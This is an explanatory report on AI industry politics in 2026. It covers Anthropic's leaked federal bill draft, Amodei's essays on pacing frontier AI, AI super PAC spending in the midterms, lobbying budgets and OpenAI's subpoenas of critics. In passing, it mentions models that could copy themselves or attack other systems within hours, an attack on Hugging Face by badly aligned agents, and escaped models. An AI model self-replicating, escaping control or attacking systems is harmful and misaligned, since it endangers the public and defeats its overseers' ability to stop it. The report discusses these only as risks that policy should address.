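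He defended the court procedure by arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial, so a court should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that the government could never use the power. He compared it to existing emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. He said that Anthropic had taken the thresholds from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them.

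Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, rejected most of this. He argued that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what the bill contains, even if it would prefer something better. He also thought the comparison with workplace safety failed, because society can usually recover from an industrial accident but might not from losing control of advanced AI. He added that even under workplace safety law, the government can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He wanted officials to be able to stop a model immediately and defend the decision in court afterwards.

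Mowshowitz is right that the government may need to act before a court can hear a lab's evidence, because a model can copy itself or attack other systems within hours. Anthropic could meet this objection and still keep the court's role by letting Commerce halt a model for a few days while the judge considers the case.

### Fear of the executive branch

One good reason to make officials go to court first is that, if they could stop a model on their own judgment, they might abuse that power, including by threatening to use it for political reasons. Anthropic had more reason than most companies to worry about this. Besides forcing Anthropic to withdraw Fable, the administration had sought to label the company a "supply chain risk" because it refused to change its Pentagon contract to allow "all lawful use" of its technology, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported.

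Before the government acted against Fable, Anthropic had already asked for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, so it did not invent this concern to defend the leaked text. A careful lab that had just lost a product to an improvised government order could sincerely want a judge involved.

But this fear explains some parts of the draft much better than others. It accounts for the court, and perhaps for the lack of rulemaking and licensing, since a hostile administration could write punitive rules or license only friendly evaluators. It doesn't explain why the court should consider only the costs of blocking. It explains the limits on states even less. State regulators and courts don't answer to the president, so someone who distrusts the federal executive should want them to keep the power to act.

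The FRONTIER Act's hearings and court review also guard against abuse. They are imperfect, since a provisional order could cost a lab 45 days of revenue from its best model before a judge hears the case. But they protect the lab without leaving a dangerous model running while the public waits for a ruling.

It's unclear how much the draft would have protected Anthropic. Cimino wrote that the court procedure wouldn't replace export controls, which the administration had used against Fable. That is hard to reconcile with Stanciuc's report that the draft barred any other agency or official from suspending a model, unless the bar applied only to suspensions for catastrophic risk. If Cimino is right, Anthropic would have given up a quick public safeguard and still been exposed to the export controls that had already hurt it.

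Hashim quotes Mowshowitz's earlier verdict that Anthropic feared having rules enforced against itself more than it worried about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. This seems a fair description of the court procedure, but it fits the provisions on security and escaped models less well, because those would have constrained Anthropic too.

### Amodei's reply

Amodei gave his own account of the draft in early December 2026, in the same reply that described his work on SB 1047. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said that some congressional offices had asked for language reflecting Anthropic's approach. He said the team went beyond its task by turning legislative concepts into a complete document, and that its wording on preemption was too broad. He described the result as something short of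 a formal bill, said he hadn't read it, and maintained that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed.

This differs somewhat from Cimino's account in October. Cimino presented the draft as a deliberate translation of the company's framework that needed some repairs, while Amodei said the team had gone beyond what it was supposed to do. Both accounts can be true, because staff can carefully produce something their chief executive never asked for. But Amodei was writing about seven weeks after a damaging leak, when he had good reason to distance himself from the draft, and nobody outside Anthropic can check what instructions he gave.

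His admission that he hadn't read the draft is more credible than most company statements about their own mistakes, because it doesn't flatter him. Before Politico printed the draft, he had published two essays that year urging governments to act quickly on AI. He also said he would personally join the company's state and federal lobbying in the coming months, which suggests he saw the lack of supervision as part of the problem.

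### The pacing essays

The best check on Amodei's claim that the company's position never changed is what he published before and after the leak. *We Must Pace the Frontier* came out in September. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had exposed what badly aligned agents could do. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, ongoing access much like that of employees. They check whether the lab follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
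2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where such agreements raise legal problems.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Amodei took the idea partly from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. An evaluator with that kind of access can notice problems that the lab leaves out of its reports. But unless someone else licenses or appoints the evaluators, a lab can choose ones it expects to get along with.

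Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, appeared on 30 November, six weeks after the leak. In it, he proposed that federal legislation contain at least five measures: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way of pacing the frontier. Lifland (2026) quotes the details in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. A lab would have to assess a new frontier model's risks each time it began training the model or using it internally. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could lengthen it. To pace development, the government could block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching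 improvements in safety and security.

Amodei also returned to preemption, writing that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor and that states should be free to go further "in most areas" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The table compares Anthropic's public positions with its private draft.

| Question | Public framework, June 2026 | Private draft, leaked October 2026 | Public essay, November 2026 |
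|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models? | A government agency, or private bodies it authorizes and inspects | Evaluators who certify themselves | Government agencies, or organizations they license |
| Who can stop a model? | The government, with protection against political favoritism | A federal court, if Commerce persuades it | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| Can states go further? | Yes, unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as the framework | Not on disclosure, evaluation, incident reports or suspending models | Yes, in most areas |
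| Does obeying federal rules protect a lab from lawsuits? | No | No, state liability law survives | No |

The private draft was weaker on the first three questions than Anthropic's public statements before and after the leak. It was consistent with those statements on liability, and Anthropic had already opposed an Illinois bill that would have shielded labs from lawsuits. The November essay can't establish what Anthropic wanted in September, because Amodei wrote it after critics had explained what was wrong with the draft. The June framework is better evidence because it came before that criticism. The draft was supposed to translate that framework, but it left out the government's role in approving evaluators, which the framework had stated plainly.

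Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supported the essay's first three measures and its call for the government to have the power to block models. He thought Amodei was too optimistic that mainly domestic action could make the risks very small, and wanted a pause in AI research while the United States sought a deal with China. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

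Amodei paired these proposals with voluntary steps that would slow Anthropic somewhat. The company would try a 14-day waiting period before using new models for AI research, and would delay one large training run by six weeks. Because these steps are voluntary, Anthropic could abandon them at any time. Lifland estimated that the 14-day wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it until then. He estimated that the delayed training run would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These estimates come from his group's model and are very uncertain, but they suggest that Anthropic gave up a little speed and could give up much more.

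### Bad faith, bargaining or weak control

If Anthropic knowingly asked Congress for weaker rules than it advocated in public, outsiders would have to doubt its other public statements, including those about its tests and safeguards. The main evidence that the changes were deliberate is that they all favor labs. Self-certified evaluators, a demanding court procedure and a bar on state suspensions each leave a lab with more control over its models, whereas honest drafting errors should sometimes make a bill too strict.

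Parts of the draft were stricter than the FRONTIER Act, though, which is evidence against a plan to weaken everything. A company trying to hide its real position would also have been unwise to send a complete bill to several congressional offices, where leaks are common. And in September Anthropic agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which would be risky for a lab with something to hide. Deliberate deception is still possible, but given these facts it isn't the most likely explanation.

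Ordinary bargaining would be the most innocent explanation. It fits preemption well, because many Republicans want it and a bill needs their votes. But it doesn't easily explain the rest of the draft. Obernolte, a Republican who had backed the moratorium on state laws, had already put his name to licensed verifiers and emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act, so Anthropic was conceding points that an important negotiator on the other side had already accepted. Anthropic may have expected more resistance in the Senate or the White House, but Cimino defended the court procedure on its merits and didn't cite such resistance.

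Even if the draft was only an opening offer, it bears on whether labs can be trusted to manage catastrophic risk themselves. A lab that trades away the government's power to act quickly is deciding for the public which protections to give up. Lobbyists for every industry make such trades, but few industries warn that their products could cause a catastrophe.

Weak internal control explains the most, especially if the policy team was also worried about the administration. Staff who had just watched the government pull one of the company's products would naturally write clauses that made this harder, and a chief executive who didn't read the draft couldn't notice that it no longer matched his essays. This explanation doesn't require anyone to have been dishonest, but it does depend on believing Amodei's account of what he knew. His colleagues are harder to excuse than he is for missing the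 mismatch, because they could have compared the draft with the company's published framework in an afternoon.

A policy team's mistake is weak direct evidence of how carefully Anthropic handles dangerous models. Different people make those decisions, probably under tighter rules. But self-custody depends on senior people noticing when their staff drift from the company's promises, and here the public corrections came only after Politico published the text and outsiders read it closely. Amodei wrote in September that incidents similar to the attack on Hugging Face, though less severe, had happened at Anthropic. If a team made a comparable mistake with a model that only the company's staff could see, there might be no outsider to catch it, which is a good argument for the licensed evaluators that the draft left out.

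## Election spending, lobbying budgets and legal pressure on critics

Since August 2025, AI executives, investors, employees and companies have spent heavily on American elections, on both sides of the argument over regulation. Election money helps decide who will write the law, and donors can also use it to warn sitting legislators what may happen if they cross an industry.

### How the money moves

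| Route | What it can pay for | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Super PAC | Unlimited spending for or against candidates | Donors and spending, in regular filings with the Federal Election Commission |
| Advocacy nonprofit | Lobbying, "issue ads" that name candidates, gifts to super PACs | Total income once a year, but not who gave it |
| Gift to a candidate | The candidate's own campaign, up to a legal limit | The donor's name and employer |
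| Registered lobbying | People who try to persuade Congress and federal agencies | Spending and subjects each quarter, but not which side the lobbyist took |

Nonprofits are the hardest of these to trace. According to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, a nonprofit can run advertisements that comment on a candidate's record on AI. As long as it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", it only has to tell the tax authorities how much it raised that year. It can also give to a super PAC, which then reports the nonprofit as the donor but not the people or companies that fund it. The two main AI networks each combine several super PACs with a nonprofit of this kind.

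### Why one network has two totals

Leading the Future is the largest of these networks. In January 2026 it said its super PACs and nonprofits had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Election filings for the same period showed $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026).

Part of the gap is money held by Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, which doesn't file with the election commission. The network claimed $70 million in cash at the end of the year. Its three super PACs reported just under $50 million, so the nonprofit presumably held the other $20 million or so.

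That still leaves most of the gap unexplained. It seems likely that the announced $125 million included pledges. If the network had received all of it and had $70 million left, it would have spent $55 million in about five months, but by its own account it had entered only two congressional races, and its best-known expense was a $10 million campaign for federal preemption. Leading the Future had said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had also given half of their eventual $50 million by the end of 2025. The second halves of these gifts come to $50 million, and the Brockmans' second half never arrived.

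Adding up the filings can also overstate the total. Leading the Future gave $5 million each to Think Big, its arm for Democrats, and American Mission, its arm for Republicans, so summing the three groups' receipts counts that $10 million twice.

### The networks and their donors

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to promote light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state AI laws. Its model was Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to help unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, a skeptic of the industry. Fortune (2025) reported at the launch that Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, also works for Fairshake.

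Very few people fund the network, although it presents itself as the voice of an industry. Inc. (2026) reported that the main super PAC had raised nearly $76 million by the middle of 2026. Andreessen and Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had given $25 million each, and the Brockmans had given $25 million together. Other backers, including the AI search company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, gave much less.

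Meta uses its own super PACs in state elections. In 2025 it set up one for California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for other states. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million. Meta funds these groups as a company, so the money reflects its views, but it is harder to tell whether the spending is about catastrophic risk. State legislatures have written every frontier AI law now in force, but they also regulate children's use of social media and chatbots, which affects far more of Meta's business than rules on catastrophic risk do.

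Public First, the main network in favor of stronger safeguards, started a few months after Leading the Future. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, received $20 million from Anthropic in 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. The network has three super PACs, including one that backs Democrats and one that backs Republicans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million.

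A smaller group, the Guardrails Alliance, draws on technology workers and campaigns for strong AI regulation and workers' rights. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that the group had raised $11.7 million by October 2026, and that AI safety groups and individual donors had by then spent $48 million on races for both parties. The gap between this total and the industry's spending is much smaller than Leading the Future's large early fundraising had suggested.

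By the end of the midterms, AI super PACs on all sides had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to the tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The figure excludes state races, where Meta focused most of its effort. Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* counts $3.69 billion of outside spending in all House and Senate races, so AI groups supplied about 2% of the total, and they spent a good deal of their share on one seat.

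### New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's law on safety disclosures by large AI developers. When he ran for Congress to succeed the retiring Jerry Nadler, Leading the Future made him its first major target. According to Stan, it spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), which uses federal records, puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Even by that figure, the race accounted for about two-fifths of the two networks' spending on primaries.

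Leading the Future opposed Bores over AI policy, but a prominent attack in its advertising was about his former job at Palantir, whose software the immigration agency ICE uses. The network tried to tie him to deportations, although one of its own backers co-founded Palantir. Bores has said he left the company because of its work for ICE.

An advertisement like this is almost no evidence of how its funders think about catastrophic risk. Consultants choose whatever message will move the voters they are targeting, as do single-issue groups of all kinds. The ad does suggest that the strategists doubted an open attack on the RAISE Act would work on Manhattan Democrats. A voter could see it many times without learning that its funders objected to an AI safety law. It therefore fell short of the standard OpenAI set out in June 2026, when it wrote that groups campaigning on AI should be "clear about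 their policy views".

Bores lost the primary in June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. Leading the Future had spent $8.1 million, but Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, which the group disliked, and supported a moratorium on building data centers. After the result, Vlasto did not claim credit for the defeat, but said the network would keep backing candidates who favored a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

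Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat" (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). Calvin wanted Bores to win, and his explanation leaves out the $15 million that Public First spent. The attacks, the publicity they attracted and the money on the other side were all part of the same campaign, so one result isn't enough to separate their effects. It does show that the side with the larger budget does not always win.

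Leading the Future may have cared less about who won than about how other legislators would react. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he began donating to candidates because he feared politicians would stay silent if a rich and ruthless group might go after them. If the threat works, legislators never introduce the bills the group opposes, and election results won't show the effect. At least one legislator spoke out anyway. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, campaigned openly against AI super PAC money and won his race for the state Senate.

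### The November results

After New York, the networks became much more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told him that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become, especially over data centers and the threat to jobs. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

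White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, gives the results of the races that were in doubt. These are some of those that drew AI money:

| Race | AI groups' spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: about $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
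| Colorado 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | Ricketts won |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |

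Stan gives a figure of $4.8 million for South Carolina. AI came up in that race, but not in a way Leading the Future would have wanted, because Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, had called Graham "Data Center Darline".

Democrats won both chambers in 2026 and took Senate seats in states as conservative as Kansas. Almost any group that backed Republicans in close races did badly, including Public First in Alabama, so the results are weak evidence that AI money backfired or that voters punished candidates who took it. Hashim (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026) thinks AI did not decide most people's votes. Hiscott and Hendrycks (*US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, 2026) cite a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress, but more named corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran.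 Nobody has published an estimate of how many votes the AI groups' spending moved.

Win rates don't help either, because a group can produce an impressive percentage by giving small sums to people who were going to win anyway. Fairshake announced that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The same caution applies to groups that support regulation. Hiscott and Hendrycks point out that Tomorrow Together, a committee that backs candidates who favor regulating AI, won all six of its races, but six wins in a landslide year prove little unless we know who was expected to win.

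Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He was probably right about the elections, but vote counts can't show whether the money made members of Congress more willing to meet the donors or more nervous about opposing them.

### Whether Brockman's gifts are evidence about OpenAI

In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, OpenAI stated that it had never given to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign. It described the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future as personal and wrote that it neither directed the network nor had "visibility into their operations". It added that no outside political group represented its views, a statement some employees were glad to see.

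Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* found reasons to doubt that the separation was so complete. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, had advised on setting up the network. People in AI policy circles believed he had picked Vlasto to help lead it, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, wrote in a May text message that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project. He later said that the "corporate funders all have a say" but dealt directly with the network's two leaders.

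Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and that its two leaders made every decision. OpenAI said Lehane had been consulted at the start but was no longer involved. Leamer may have used the company's name as shorthand for its president, which would make both sides' statements about the funding true. That would still mean somebody running part of the operation thought of Brockman's money as OpenAI's, and the legislators being targeted could easily have thought so too.

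Transformer also noted that the network's positions had moved with OpenAI's. After employees objected to OpenAI's support for the Illinois liability shield, the company dropped that support and endorsed SB 315, the state's audit law. Build American AI then endorsed it too, after it had passed. Leading the Future also endorsed the RAISE Act, whose sponsor it had spent millions opposing. OpenAI's influence could explain these shifts, but so could the polls, since the whole industry was finding that opposing AI rules was unpopular. Andreessen and Horowitz had also given twice as much as the Brockmans, and another group their firm supports continued to oppose both laws.

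So the gifts are fairly weak evidence of OpenAI's corporate policy, but better evidence about Brockman. That still matters for catastrophic risk because, under self-custody, a few executives decide whether a dangerous model goes ahead, and Brockman is one of the most senior people at OpenAI. He also acts for the company in Washington. In the autumn of 2026 he was one of six technology executives who signed a safety agreement with President Trump that promised independent audits, according to *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, a report from the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網. A donor can want one national law for decent reasons, and Brockman gave most or all of his money before the campaign against Bores had really begun. He said in May that he disagreed with some of the network's spending. But he knew the network was modelled on Fairshake, which was known for defeating politicians who wanted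 to regulate its donors.

About ten days after OpenAI's June post, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about the distraction the network had caused and had no plans to give more. He did not announce this publicly, and it became known only when the New York Times reported it on 30 September (Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, used internal messages to describe the pressure from staff.

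This is one of the few cases where outsiders can see an internal check on a lab's leadership work. Employees with no formal power over the president's private money got him to stop donating it. But they had unusual advantages, since the donations were in public filings, journalists were already writing about them, and OpenAI lost nothing when he stopped. An employee worried about a secret model with large commercial value would have none of these advantages.

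### Whether spending in favor of regulation shows good faith

Responsibility for Anthropic's gift to Public First Action is clearer, because the company gave it in its own name. The laws that Public First supports would bind Anthropic, and a lab that planned to ignore its safety promises would have little reason to pay for people who want to enforce them. The gift is therefore some evidence that Anthropic means its promises, but not strong evidence, because $20 million is a small sum for a leading AI company and the gift could also help it recruit researchers who care about safety, win allies in Congress, and burden competitors whose safety practices are weaker.

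Anthropic's election spending, like the Brockmans' $25 million, shows that the donor cares about the result, but it doesn't show why. The spending may have hurt Anthropic more politically than financially. Curi reported in October that allies of Trump had begun a new line of attack against Anthropic and safety advocates. The company had other quarrels with the administration, so its election spending can explain only part of this. Still, a lab interested only in good relations with the administration would have chosen a safer cause.

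Anthropic has a disclosure problem too. According to Sledge, the company stipulated that its money could not go toward elections. Yet in the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to the super PAC backing Bores. The nonprofit could have honored the condition by using other donors' money for the transfer. But a $20 million gift for other work still frees up other donors' money for elections, so the restriction has less practical effect than it appears to. Public First Action also doesn't have to name its donors, so voters in New York could not find out who had supplied the money for the transfer, and the objection to Build American AI's secrecy applies here too.

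Days after OpenAI's June post criticized astroturfing, meaning campaigns that pose as spontaneous public opinion, the nonprofit Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind several anonymous fake accounts on X. The journalist Taylor Lorenz and the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, had exposed the accounts. The fake accounts are worse than Build American AI's secrecy about its donors, and nothing comparable has come to light about Public First.

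The most persuasive donations on the pro-regulation side are probably the smallest. People who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to Bores, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, all candidates who favored AI regulation, according to an analysis that Inc. cites. Stan reports that in July some OpenAI staff also pledged a total of more than $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance. An Anthropic employee who gives to Public First is on the same side as their employer and may own shares that benefit. The OpenAI donors, under their own names, were opposing a network that their company's president had funded, and stricter rules could lower the value of their shares. They see the models and the safety work from inside, so their donations in support of more outside control carry some weight. However, they are a small, self-selected group, and their donations don't show how many colleagues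 disagree with them.

### Federal lobbying budgets

According to company disclosure filings, Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent around $3 million each. Google and Microsoft fell in between. Spending grew fastest at the two younger labs. OpenAI had reported $1.76 million for 2024 and Anthropic $720,000, so Anthropic's spending roughly quadrupled.

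These figures are of very little help in judging which company to trust. Meta's lobbyists also work on privacy, competition, children's safety and taxes, and the filings don't divide the total by subject. A filing may name a bill without showing whether the lobbyist wanted it to pass, so the totals don't distinguish spending to strengthen an audit requirement from spending to remove it. They also leave out state lobbying, which matters a great deal for frontier AI.

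Anthropic both pushed for state safety laws and circulated a weak federal bill, so the rapid growth in its lobbying budget could reflect either effort. Lobbying budgets are a better guide to a company's capacity than to its aims. A lab that can pay a large team to follow every committee hearing has an advantage over a state legislator with a handful of staff, or a nonprofit that has to choose which bills to read.

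### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

OpenAI has also subpoenaed some of the groups that argue for AI laws. In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin with a subpoena from OpenAI at his home. OpenAI had also subpoenaed his employer, Encode. When Calvin made this public in October, he said that OpenAI had demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was a sponsor of SB 53, which was still before the legislature when the subpoena arrived.

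OpenAI said the subpoenas were part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop the company from restructuring as a more conventional business. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk on that point. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied publicly to Calvin that the company wanted to know who was funding the groups that had opposed it, and that subpoenas are an ordinary part of litigation. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had commented on how to harmonize it with other standards. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode.

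A company in a costly lawsuit can reasonably ask whether its opponent is secretly paying for supposedly independent support. Almost any firm's lawyers would consider it, so a narrow request about money from Musk would reveal very little about whether OpenAI is trustworthy. But OpenAI also requested Encode's messages about SB 53, which had no obvious bearing on who had paid for a brief about OpenAI's corporate structure. It also subpoenaed groups that had taken no part in the lawsuit, such as the Midas Project. That group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI wanted to know which journalists, congressional offices and former employees his group had talked to about the restructuring. NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas, all of them critics of OpenAI.

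The best innocent explanation for the breadth of the requests is that litigators habitually ask for more than they need and expect the other side to object. Calvin's explanation was that OpenAI was using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics while a bill was pending. The public evidence doesn't establish that intention. Either way, a small nonprofit has to hire lawyers, and its sources may stop talking to it. OpenAI's executives could have foreseen these effects. Joshua Achiam, then the company's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", adding that he might be risking his career by saying so.

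OpenAI's subpoenas of its critics bear more directly than anything else it has done in politics on whether it can manage catastrophic risks without a binding check. Without one, the public depends on employees who speak up, journalists who listen to them and small groups that compare a lab's conduct with its promises. Subpoenas for their correspondence make that work more expensive and more frightening. OpenAI had earlier asked departing staff to give up the right to criticize it, a practice it abandoned in 2024 after it became public. The two episodes are not fully independent, since many of the same executives were in charge, but both put pressure on people who might tell outsiders that something had gone wrong.

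## Research on industry influence, and whether lobbying predicts risk-taking

Letters, leaked drafts and donations show what particular companies did about particular laws. Researchers have also studied the industry's influence more systematically, but most of them ask how AI companies shape policy. The argument for distrusting a lab because of its lobbying depends on a separate question, whether companies that resist rules also handle danger worse. The most useful evidence on this comes from other industries, because there are too few frontier labs to study statistically.

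### The channels of influence

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts in January and February 2024 about how companies influence American policy on general-purpose AI. Of the 17 interviews, two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with experts in the EU and UK. The team did not contact anyone who then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Each interviewee saw a list of possible channels of influence and said which ones mattered most at the time.

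| Channel | What it means | Interviews naming it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners, briefings and other direct lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding and access to computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing only the favorable parts | 9 |
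| Status | Benefiting from policymakers' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing policymakers through the press | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations and similar favors | 4 |

Agenda-setting includes arguments, such as the claim that regulation would make the United States lose a race with China, and companies' own safety policies. Some interviewees worried that documents like Anthropic's first safety framework and the White House commitments would set the agenda for regulation. To some extent they did, since SB 53 and its successors require labs to publish and follow frameworks that the labs write themselves. That isn't necessarily a bad outcome, because lawmakers had little else to copy and a promise is more useful when it can be enforced. But it means the labs had influenced these laws before anyone introduced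 a bill.

Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors, the danger in Stigler's theory, and two of those three doubted that it applied to AI. Dickinson expects large technology companies to shape any law written for their technology and agencies to be too slow to fix the results, so he wants fewer such laws. The record since 2024 fits the majority's fear better, because the main frontier bills exempted small developers, and the large companies that lobbied on them mostly tried to loosen or block them.

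Wei and colleagues count influence as regulatory capture only if it leads to a policy that harms the public interest. By that standard, most of the people they interviewed did not think companies had captured American AI policy by early 2024.

The counts show which channels experts had noticed, not how well each one works. They may also reflect the list that interviewees saw, and the study interviewed no current employees of developers, who might have disagreed. Some of the answers are also out of date. Experts named donations as important in only four interviews, but they were speaking more than a year before Leading the Future existed. The study also treats the industry mostly as a group, so readers can't use it to judge whether to trust Anthropic more than Meta.

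Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that AI firms benefit when technical arguments about safety lead regulators to rely on voluntary standards, according to the summary in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026). Two examples from OpenAI's lobbying are its 2022 white paper for European officials and its 2025 letter to California, which both offered voluntary measures as a reason to apply fewer legal duties.

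Safety work can be real even when a company uses it to lobby against regulation. The same test can help engineers and help a lobbyist argue that no law is needed. Companies can also use their safety expertise to argue for regulation, as Anthropic did when it backed the Massachusetts evaluations. It matters whether a lab lets outsiders check its safety work or offers that work as a reason to avoid outside checks.

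### What businesses tell federal agencies

Federal agencies often invite public comments before they write a rule. A rich industry could use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material that only the industry can assess, a tactic scholars call information capture. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of it in comments on 40 potential AI regulations and requests for information from ten agencies. They started with 13,698 comments and removed short ones, duplicates and mass campaigns, which left 2,664. They then used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

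Businesses cited fewer sources than most other organizations. A business comment of average length cited about four. Comments of the same length from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many, those from government bodies about twice as many, and those from trade associations 1.7 times as many. Businesses also relied heavily on websites and cited far less research. Trade associations cited legal sources at about three times the rate of businesses, which suggests that companies leave some of the formal argument to their associations.

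Thirty-eight commenters produced more than half of all commenters' citations of their own work, and only ten of the 38 were businesses. But when businesses cited their own research, about 64% of those citations were to preprints (papers not yet peer-reviewed), compared with 39% for universities.

These results count against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with evidence in public comments. Companies may still have influence, because a firm with regular access to officials may have little need for a well-referenced comment. Tran and colleagues make a similar point about the industry's advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

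They also interpret the low citation counts as clear evidence that businesses advocate for a particular policy. That goes beyond their data, since they did not examine how commenters used the sources they cited. A lab that described its own unpublished test results would cite nothing and might still be the most useful commenter. The business category also includes all kinds of companies that commented, so the averages are weak evidence about frontier labs.

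### Do firms that lobby take more risks?

The closest test of whether lobbying predicts risk-taking comes from American mortgage lending before the 2008 financial crisis. In *A Fistful of Dollars*, the economists Deniz Igan, Prachi Mishra and Thierry Tressel matched lenders' federal lobbying reports with data on the mortgages they made between 2000 and 2007.

Lenders that lobbied more on mortgage lending and securitization (bundling loans and selling them to investors) made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes. Their lending also grew faster, as did the share of it they securitized. In 2008, more borrowers fell behind on their payments in the areas where these lenders had grown fastest. These lenders' shares did unusually badly when Bear Stearns needed rescuing and when Lehman Brothers collapsed, and unusually well when the government announced its bailout.

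There are at least three ways to explain the link:

- Lobbying may have led to risk-taking, because lenders that kept rules weak or expected a rescue had less reason to be careful.
- Risk-taking may have led to lobbying, because lenders that already made risky loans had the most to lose from stricter rules.
- Optimism about house prices may have caused both, in which case the lenders were honest but wrong.

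Policymakers would want to know which explanation is right, since weakening lobbyists would reduce risk only under the first. But under all three, lobbying helps to identify the lenders that took more risk, so someone who only wants to know which lenders to worry about doesn't need to choose between them. Even the optimistic lenders were a danger, which matters for AI because a lab can sincerely believe that its models are safe and be wrong.

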